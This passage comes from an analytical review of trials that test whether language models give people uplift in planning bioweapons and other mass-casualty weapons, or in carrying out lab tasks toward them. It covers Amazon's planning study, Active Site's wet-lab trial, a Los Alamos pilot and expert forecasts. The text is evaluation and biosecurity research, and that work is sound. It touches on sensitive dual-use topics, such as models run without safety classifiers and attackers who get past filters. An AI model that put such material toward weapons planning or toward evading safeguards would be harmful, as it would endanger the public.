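The first day lasted six hours and the second four. People without the model could use an ordinary search engine.

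This design measures two kinds of help, which Gupta and colleagues call generative and revisionist uplift. Generative uplift is how much the model helps people create a plan, measured by comparing group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is how much the model helps people improve a plan they have already written, measured by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

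Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators had removed phrases that would reveal this. Technical experts scored each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated, among other things, whether the authorities would stop the plot. If two graders differed by at least 3 points on the scale, or by 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert joined them.

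Amazon set a demanding rule for what would count as material uplift. At least one measure had to meet two conditions:

1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of tests.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's full range, which means one point on the 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a probability.

The same measure had to meet both conditions in both comparisons, for creating a plan and for revising one. The second condition prevents a large trial from producing a finding based on a trivial difference. Requiring success in both comparisons is harder to defend. A model that raised the accuracy of new plans from 4 to 7, but that of revised plans only from 4 to 4.8, would greatly help someone starting from nothing, yet it would fail the rule on that measure. Gupta and colleagues argue that agreement between the comparisons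 gives more confidence that an improvement is real. Some protection against false alarms was certainly necessary, since any of the many measures and stages could trigger a finding. But the statistical correction already provides much of it, and in a test for dangerous abilities a missed danger may well do more harm than a false alarm.

Only the radiological domain met the rule:

| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical benchmark | Material uplift |
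|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in about two thirds of the chemical plans and two thirds of the radiological ones (first column of figures). An evaluation of the model's advice alone would have rated the two domains as equally dangerous. But comparing people with and without the model showed that those with it wrote materially better plans only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, the operational side of revised plans improved somewhat, but the science did not.

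The next two columns come from an additional test of reliability. Amazon compared the graders' estimated chance that a plan would deliver its weapon (or, in the nuclear scenario, the material) with how often real plots had got that far. The threshold was 7% for radiological weapons and 26% for biological ones. The radiological threshold was lower partly because the historical record is so thin, with 42 plots, of which three led to the use of a weapon. The radiological plans passed with an estimate of 23%, which would have failed the biological threshold. The reliability results are therefore a poor guide to which domain is the most dangerous, but they do not affect the finding of material uplift, which used a separate rule.

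### How far to trust the Amazon result

Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomized trial in a table comparing it with earlier work. In describing their method, however, they say only that they tried to give the three groups a similar mix of experience with language models, not that they assigned participants at random. If recruiters or organizers influenced who joined which group, the groups could differ in motivation or scientific ability without anybody noticing.

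The comparison for revised plans has a different problem, because no group revised a plan without the model. Group A had a second day and four more hours to reconsider its work. Most people's second drafts are better than their first, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A fourth group that returned on the second day with only a search engine would have shown how much. Without that group, the comparison is likely to exaggerate the model's contribution, which is one good reason not to treat it as sufficient evidence of uplift.

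The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531 participants, four more than the stated total, but this difference is too small to change any conclusion. Gupta and colleagues report 67 graders, while their separate figures for technical and operational experts add up to 78. This is probably because, as they say, the radiological and nuclear specialists were largely the same people. Counting those 11 only once gives 67.

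After the trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses found and updated its content moderation. Amazon then retested the model, and Gupta and colleagues say that it no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no scores for the retest. The changes may have made the model refuse more often without removing the underlying knowledge, in which case the retest was mainly a test of the safeguards. That may be enough for deciding whether to release a model behind those safeguards, but the result would be much less reassuring if someone later found a way around them.

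### Plans that nobody carries out

All the trials that used written plans relied on experts to guess whether the plans would work, and the Amazon results give an idea of how uncertain those guesses are. Two groups of experts read the same model-assisted biological plans and estimated the chance that they would cause mass casualties. The technical experts' average was 2.6%, and the operational experts' was about 20%. Some disagreement is natural between people with such different expertise, but nobody can (or should) test the estimates to learn which group was closer to the truth. Gupta and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable limit of such research.

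Grading a plan stage by stage can also make a small improvement look more important than it is. Amazon told its experts to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which makes the scores easier to compare. But if a project has six stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A model that raises one stage to 60% reaches Amazon's 10-point minimum for that stage, but raises the chance of completing the whole project to only 1.9%. A model that raised all six stages to 60% would increase that chance to 4.7%, nearly three times the original figure.

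Graders may also reward the way an answer is written. In OpenAI's trial, participants with GPT-4 tended to give longer answers with more relevant details, and OpenAI could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down. A model includes details by default that people searching the web often leave out, even when they have read and understood them. Amazon tried to limit this effect by telling graders not to mark a plan down for using short bullet points if the important steps were there, but graders still cannot tell when someone knew a detail and left it out.

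Even a perfect written plan doesn't show that the participant could carry it out. Following a procedure takes manual skill, and noticing that a step has failed and working out why takes experience. A model might help with these too, perhaps more than it helps with writing, so a trial of written plans could miss both the practical obstacles and the model's help in overcoming them. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions for dangerous work were already easier to find online than it had expected, although biological attacks have been rare. It suspected that access to laboratories and practical expertise were the more likely bottlenecks. If so, these trials have mostly measured help with the easier part of the work.

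## What have trials found when participants work in a laboratory?

The main evidence on hands-on work comes from two trials, one with 153 participants and one with 10. In the larger trial, four people completed the main set of laboratory tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models, and five completed it with only the internet. Most secondary results favored the people with models, but chance could usually explain the differences.

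*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The paper describes earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small or short.

### Eight weeks without instructions

The participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were probably faster learners than most people, since the 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

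Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment, so the course cannot explain a difference between the arms. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. Each arm had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours).

Participants in the control arm could use search engines, textbooks, research papers and YouTube. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email, chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants in the model arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at first included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They could also use GPT-5 once it came out, about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges.

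The five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of materials that included some they didn't need. They had to find a procedure themselves and could try as often as they liked.

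This is a demanding test of independent learning, but it leaves out much of a real project. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. For safety, they kept the tasks separate, so no participant took one piece of work from beginning to end.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Each sample had a code, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two arms' together.

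Before participants began, Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome, which was the share of each arm that completed all three core tasks. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned who was in which arm. They also changed some rules. For example, after the trial ended, they lowered the success threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of the original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original level reliably. They did not know which arm this change would help, so it is not a reason to distrust the comparison between arms. However, the success rates in both arms depend partly on a threshold that the researchers chose after the trial.

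The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Four people against five

In the model arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control arm. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

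The nine people who succeeded seem to have been unusually capable. In the control arm, 14 people completed the DNA task and 9 produced the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, fewer than two people would be expected to complete both (14 × 9 / 76 ≈ 1.7), yet five completed both and the cell task as well. The pattern is weaker in the model arm, where about two were expected and four were observed. The primary outcome therefore depended heavily on how random assignment divided a few talented people between the arms. If two of the five in the control arm had been assigned to the model arm instead, the main finding could have been that models helped.

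### Results for the separate tasks

Hong and colleagues had also registered the success rate on each task after the pipetting warm-up as a secondary outcome:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
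| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The model arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and are easier to pass when the result points that way. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill.

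Other measures of the same task support a real effect. On average, people with models succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner than the control arm (P = 0.02), and they typically needed three attempts rather than four. The researchers had listed time to success as an exploratory measure in their analysis plan, so they did not choose it after seeing the results. They found no significant difference in speed for assembling DNA or producing the virus.

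In the control arm, more than half of the novices learned to grow human cells using only the internet, although biologists usually learn such work from an experienced colleague. This is a reason to doubt that beginners need a teacher, human or chatbot, for every laboratory skill.

The last preregistered results concern milestones, partial successes that the researchers had defined for each task after the warm-up. The model arm reached three of the four milestones more often than the other arm, including those for growing cells (75.3% versus 64.5%) and measuring RNA (18.2% versus 9.2%). Ten people in each arm reached the milestone for producing the virus. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

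### The analyses made afterwards

Because so few participants finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model, which they fitted after the trial. The model estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates toward one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

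For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. (The upper limit matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence.)

The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though four people in the model arm did so, against five in the other arm. The estimate is still above 1 because the calculation treats that difference as mostly noise and draws on the other results, which favored the models. This is reasonable if the models have a similar effect on each task. But if they help people grow cells and mislead them when assembling DNA, the average hides both effects, and five tasks are too few to show how much the effects vary.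 The estimate of 1.42 is a useful best guess about the models of mid-2025, but it should not replace the registered result.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the model arm reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. Using a second Bayesian model, the researchers estimated the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Their public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, lists 17 steps, again with one exception.

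The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can put an arm ahead at every later step. Some of the early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had begun. One of them may have been too easy to pass. When Rodriguez and colleagues later checked the model arm's notebooks, they counted 33 people who had chosen the right DNA pieces, compared with 56 in the original coding. Models most likely helped people begin and get further into the work. It is unknown whether this help would have led to more finished projects if participants had had another two months in the laboratory.

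### Dropouts and forbidden chatbots

Active Site paid participants in its eight-week trial by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. In each arm, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions. The other 25 people, 12 in the control arm and 13 in the model arm, left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept all of them in the arms the statistician had assigned them to. Because both arms lost similar numbers, the losses probably did little to distort the comparison.

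Among the 128 regular attenders, the advantage in growing cells becomes statistically significant, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, having a model could affect who gives up, so leaving out the dropouts undoes some of the random assignment. The figure for all 153 people is therefore safer. For the other tasks, the two analyses agree.

Few control participants seem to have secretly used chatbots. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 said they had never used a language model during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion. The other seven did not answer, and people who broke a rule may not admit it. But the laboratory's computers and network blocked chatbots, and participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home. Secret use could have hidden a large benefit only if many participants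 had broken that rule and then lied about it.

### How participants used the models

People in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. They searched the web less than the control arm did. Use varied widely, from people who barely used the models to one who generated about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

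Heavier use of the models, measured by the amount of text or the number of pictures, did not predict who would succeed at growing cells. But nobody assigned participants to use the models more or less, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit of heavier use.

Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.91 times the odds of success with the cells. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.8 for access to a model. If that figure is roughly right, access made about as much difference on this task as a one-standard-deviation difference in reasoning score. Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped weaker or stronger reasoners more, or that the benefit depended on earlier experience with biology or chatbots. They could examine this only for the cell task,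 and a trial of this size would probably detect only a very large difference between such groups.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control arm became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with access to models came to think the models were helping less. Frustration and effort were similar in the two arms, so this lower opinion probably did not come just from being tired of the work.

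Some of their disappointment may have come from the models' bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

### What experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these forecasts with the outcome. Each forecast in the table is a group's median, and the last column divides the second figure by the first. The top row shows the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, based on pilot work.

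| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group of forecasters overestimated the success rates in both arms. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them most, expecting nearly a third of complete beginners to succeed without AI. They also expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, which was closer to the result, so they mainly misjudged novices rather than AI. This is weak evidence that expertise in a subject makes people worse at such forecasts, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

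The researchers had assumed that models would raise the success rate for assembling DNA from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain they expected in any core task. Instead, it was the only task on which the model arm did worse than the arm without a model, and fewer than 20% of participants in each arm succeeded. Their assumption that 53% of participants would succeed at growing cells without a model was almost exactly right.

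The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change makes sense, because novices with chatbots are only one possible source of such an outbreak.

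When Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat that found uplift, in which 25% succeeded with newer models and 5% without, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, argues in his post for METR (2026) that the trial's lasting value lies partly in showing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed. This gives people a baseline for interpreting later results, such as a rise of 15 percentage points.

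After seeing the first trial's results, forecasters predicted that 7% of participants with access to a model would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five successes, one more than in 2025. The forecasters had good reason to be cautious because they had overestimated those first results, but Parry and colleagues note that models have tended to improve faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected.

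### The Los Alamos pilot

The smaller trial had the opposite problem, because too many control participants succeeded. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research center, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly gave five of them internet access and the other five internet access plus OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Participants who failed could try once more.

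| Stage reached | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference in the first row, 60% against 20%, could be due to chance. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded at once in either group, random assignment alone would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. The bottom row matters most, because Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detection of the protein. One person in each group finished the procedure without producing any protein that the analysis could detect.

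An expert also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have done alone. The researchers therefore warn against treating the control group's success as a true baseline. They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any benefit from AI can be detected. The core tasks in Active Site's trial were about that hard, but almost nobody completed them with AI either, which left very few successes to compare.

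The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw while preparing it. They first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, because they expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual help. Most volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The assistant also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1 for the trial itself. It worked through text and seemed to avoid the red-button mistake, though participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

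These observations come from a few people using an early product, but they show that a model's usefulness in a laboratory can depend on things no question set would test, such as whether its instructions match the machine in front of the user. A better interface could therefore increase uplift even if the underlying model stayed the same.

### The models of 2026

No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated such a trial as future work. They found that newer models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and handle badly written prompts better. These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift, but they are about the models' advice and don't show how well novices can follow it in a laboratory.

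By then, the newest models in Active Site's trial were more than a year old, and most of the work had taken place before their release. The result therefore doesn't show whether current models give novices practical help. Newer models may give better advice, but that may only get people as far as a physical step at which they fail. Repeating the same tasks with current models could show whether this happens, particularly if more people completed the DNA task and researchers could see how many of them then produced the virus.

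An even larger gap is the absence of trained biologists, since both trials recruited only novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

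## Why do benchmarks and laboratory trials disagree?

The disagreement is sharpest over assembling DNA. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight sets of written questions, and several models matched or beat experts on a set about this kind of work. Hong and colleagues chose the models for Active Site's laboratory trial partly by their scores on such questions. Yet in the trial, assembling DNA was the only task on which novices with models did slightly worse than those without them.

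The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Justen measured how well models answer an expert's questions, and the trial measured what beginners could get done in eight weeks. Researchers have offered four explanations for the gap. The work may need skills that text cannot convey, the models may have given wrong advice, the beginners may have failed to draw out what the models knew, or the tasks may have been too hard to finish in the time. All four could be partly true, but they have different implications. Better models would correct wrong advice but might do little for people who lack manual skill, while practice could make people better at using existing models.

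### Skill that text does not convey

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through experience and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and depends on muscle memory and trained senses. According to Hindustan Times, textbooks alone cannot teach the essential skill of knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

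Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. With other scientists at SecureBio, they estimated how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
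| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These figures are the scientists' judgment, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the trial's results fit the upper rows fairly well. Without a teacher, most of the control arm learned to measure small volumes and to grow cells. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so an attacker could do without the expert judgment in the bottom rows. The trial cannot settle that claim, because its tasks were harmless and separate and did not form a complete route to misuse.

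If manual skill were the main obstacle, models should have helped least with the most manual work. If anything, the results suggest the opposite. The evidence of a benefit was strongest for growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, which starts with choices that a person can make at a computer. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they give some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge explains the whole result.

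Some skills are easier to show on video than to describe in writing. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique better than text, which would explain why both arms rated YouTube above any single model. Revill and Jefferson argue more generally that information and communications technology has partly eroded the tacit-knowledge barrier. A chatbot that mostly returns text may therefore add little beyond what the control arm already learned from video.

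### Wrong advice from the models

The most detailed evidence about the models' mistakes comes from an analysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants in the model arm had done, and read those participants' conversations with the models. They focused on the planning stage of the DNA task, when participants had to select the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. Planning needs no manual skill, and the researchers expected models to get it right if participants supplied enough context.

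In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks and recoded each person by the pieces and method used in their last attempt:

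| Stage | People in the model arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a planning mistake that skill at lab work could not have fixed. Of the 29 who had planned correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate the original coding implied (12 of 56, or 21%). If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, roughly a third of the arm. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be better at lab work.

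The table counts participants' choices rather than models' errors. Someone who used the wrong pieces may have followed bad advice, ignored good advice or never asked the model. Bad advice is a likely cause, because Rodriguez and colleagues often found it in the conversations, and Hong and colleagues also report that models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. But it is uncertain how many of the 31 planning failures came from a model's error.

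Classifying participants by their last attempt may also exaggerate the role of planning. Suppose someone chose the right pieces, failed through poor technique, blamed the choice and switched to different pieces. That person would count as a planning failure, although the original problem was technique.

A further difficulty is that these counts concern only the model arm. They help explain why people with models did worse than forecasters had expected, but they don't explain why those people did no better than the control arm, where 14 completed the same task. For that, one would need to know how often the control arm planned correctly. Hong and colleagues found that the model arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner, while the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. The models apparently made people faster without making them more accurate. (That comparison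 concerns what people requested, so it may miss the same mistakes that the notebooks later revealed.)

### Knowledge that novices did not draw out

A model that can produce the right information may still not give it to a person who doesn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may leave out an important detail and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Benchmark evidence can also be tidier than laboratory evidence. According to OpenAI, tests built from images in scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday laboratory work.

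Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models coped badly with poorly written prompts, so weak prompting partly explains the wrong advice. A model that gives experts correct answers but beginners incorrect ones would do well on a benchmark and badly in a trial of novices.

A newer benchmark shows something similar in models working alone. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. (It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench.) Each of the 20 tasks had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of them. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

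An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice usually could not. However, the test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. A laboratory's actual decision is also not always the only good one, so agents may have lost some points for choosing reasonable alternatives.

The trial's own evidence on this explanation is mixed. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, so they had some skill at using the models. They could have uploaded more pictures, but uploading more did not predict success with the cells. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, the best models working alone usually outscored the novices who were using them. This is better evidence that people can fail to draw on all of a model's ability, though only on written questions.

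Researchers could fairly easily test whether the problem was the novices' prompting or gaps in the models' knowledge, at least for planning the DNA task. They could give the same 2025 models an expert's full description of the problem and count how often they choose correctly. If the models usually succeeded, the novices' prompts would largely explain the poor results. If they still failed, the older benchmark had overstated what the models could do even on written tasks.

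### Tasks too hard for either arm

Active Site attributes the low success rates in both arms to the difficulty of the tasks, the short timetable and the participants' inexperience. Participants had less than the full eight weeks for the later tasks, because the researchers released the tasks in stages and let people attempt the virus only after they had succeeded with the cells. In the model arm, 17 of 77 people never requested materials for assembling DNA.

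Difficult tasks can hide a model's benefit, although difficulty alone cannot explain why the arms did equally well, since both faced the same tasks. If a model saves someone two weeks on a task that would otherwise take six months, neither that person nor a similar one in the control arm will finish within eight weeks, and a count of finishers will show no difference. The model arm's lead on most of the intermediate steps fits this explanation. A longer trial could test it, as could one that started everyone at the step where most people had stopped.

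Wrong choices before the bench work seem to be the best-supported explanation for the model arm's disappointing results in the DNA task, whether those choices came from the models' errors or the novices' questions. Manual skill still matters, because 17 of the 29 people who had planned correctly did not succeed. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for the virus production task, where manual skill may well have mattered more.

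### Could the real danger be greater than the trial suggests?

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a four-hour lesson on using models and could open them only during sessions. Someone planning an attack could practice for a year, work at night and enlist friends. Righetti, in his post for METR, points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Many people learn slowly, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues accept that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

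The effect of motivation is harder to assess. The participants were paid by the hour and had no cause to fight for, so a fanatic might persist where they gave up. Stronger motivation would probably raise the success rate with or without a model, and it is unclear how it would affect the difference between the two arms.

The ban on asking other people for help may have made the models look more useful than they are. It probably hurt the control arm more, because its members had no chatbot to ask instead. A real attacker without AI might get an answer from a stranger.

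### Could it be smaller?

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and kept them separate. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the trial used a simpler virus than influenza and left out the engineering needed to turn a pathogen into a weapon. She calculates that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, so help with a few steps would hardly matter.

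That calculation allows only one attempt per step. If people could try each step three times, with the same chance every time, they would get through a step 87.5% of the time and through all seven about 39% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who misunderstands a procedure may fail in the same way every time. It may also be hard to tell that a step has failed. Still, the example shows that success depends heavily on whether people can detect their mistakes and try again, and a good model might help them do that.

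Participants were given a laboratory, so their success rates are certainly too high as a forecast of what novices could do alone. The measured uplift from AI isn't necessarily too high, because both arms had the same equipment. It could even be too low, since Olvera herself thinks that AI helps substantially with obtaining materials, a stage the trial left out.

The missing safety classifiers affected only the model arm. The result is therefore probably too high for an ordinary user of a filtered product, but it may be about right for someone who can get past the filters.

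### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics think the trial recruited the wrong people, because past attackers often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was probably a government biodefense scientist. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they may benefit from a better model long before novices do. The critics argue that if developers wait for novices to succeed, the warning will come too late.

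Hong and colleagues give this objection some support. They suggest that a difference in expertise may explain why their results look so much worse than recent demonstrations in which trained researchers used AI systems successfully. OpenAI's 2024 trial also found a larger gain among biologists than among students, but the biologists used a model that refused less.

The usual reply is that people without biological training far outnumber specialists. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, whatever their training. There would be about 100 such people among 100 million without biological training, compared with an average of 0.1 among 100,000 specialists. The two groups would be equally dangerous only if a specialist were a thousand times more likely to succeed, which might be true if a novice's chance is close to zero. Motive and training are also not independent, because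 a group such as Aum can seek out or train specialists.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that people with the motive for an attack rarely have the expertise and resources to carry it out. If AI supplied the missing expertise, it would remove a protection that has worked fairly well so far. This is a reason to keep testing novices even if AI helps experts first, because those tests help show whether AI changes who could attempt an attack at all.

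A small gain for experts might make a rare attack much worse, while a large gain for novices might make attacks more common. Trials with people in between, such as graduates who know most of a procedure but get stuck at one or two points, may give the best early warning. Half the participants in Active Site's trial were from biological fields, so the trial came a little closer to testing this group than the word "novice" suggests, but all the participants were new to the techniques.

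### Why expert trials are harder to run

Righetti thinks trials with experts are feasible and essential, but he expects success to be hard to define. He also expects teams of experts to be harder to recruit than novices, and their work to need stricter supervision because it would be closer to real dangers.

Experts also vary far more than beginners do. A recent graduate and a laboratory head with 20 years of experience might both qualify as experts, and one or two exceptional people could decide the result of a small trial. Researchers could give each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and have half the participants use the model first. Comparing each expert's two results removes much of the problem of unequal ability. However, the tasks must be equally hard, and nothing learned in the first should help with the second, which is difficult to arrange when the work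 lasts for weeks.

Experts may also be so good at a standard procedure that a model can help them only a little. If 80% succeed without it, even a perfect model could raise the success rate only to 100%, a factor of 1.25. Researchers could instead measure time or quality, or choose a problem that nobody has solved, though it might take a long time to find out whether an answer to such a problem was right.

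### What each result supports

Justen's scores are good evidence that the models of early 2025 held expert knowledge and could produce it when asked precisely, but weak evidence about what a beginner would do with the answers. Active Site's result applies to 153 people in Boston with little laboratory experience, who used the models of mid-2025 on five harmless tasks. It is strong evidence that those models had not turned ordinary beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about what a graduate student, or a group with a year to work, could do with them.

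Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals" as a source of evidence, but he doesn't want them to be the only source, and the DNA task shows why. A written test is enough to show whether a new model reliably chooses the right pieces, even when a beginner describes the problem badly. If it does, one obstacle has shrunk. Finding out how many more people then finish the task would still require another laboratory trial with beginners.

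## Do trials suit cyberattack, persuasion and AI research?

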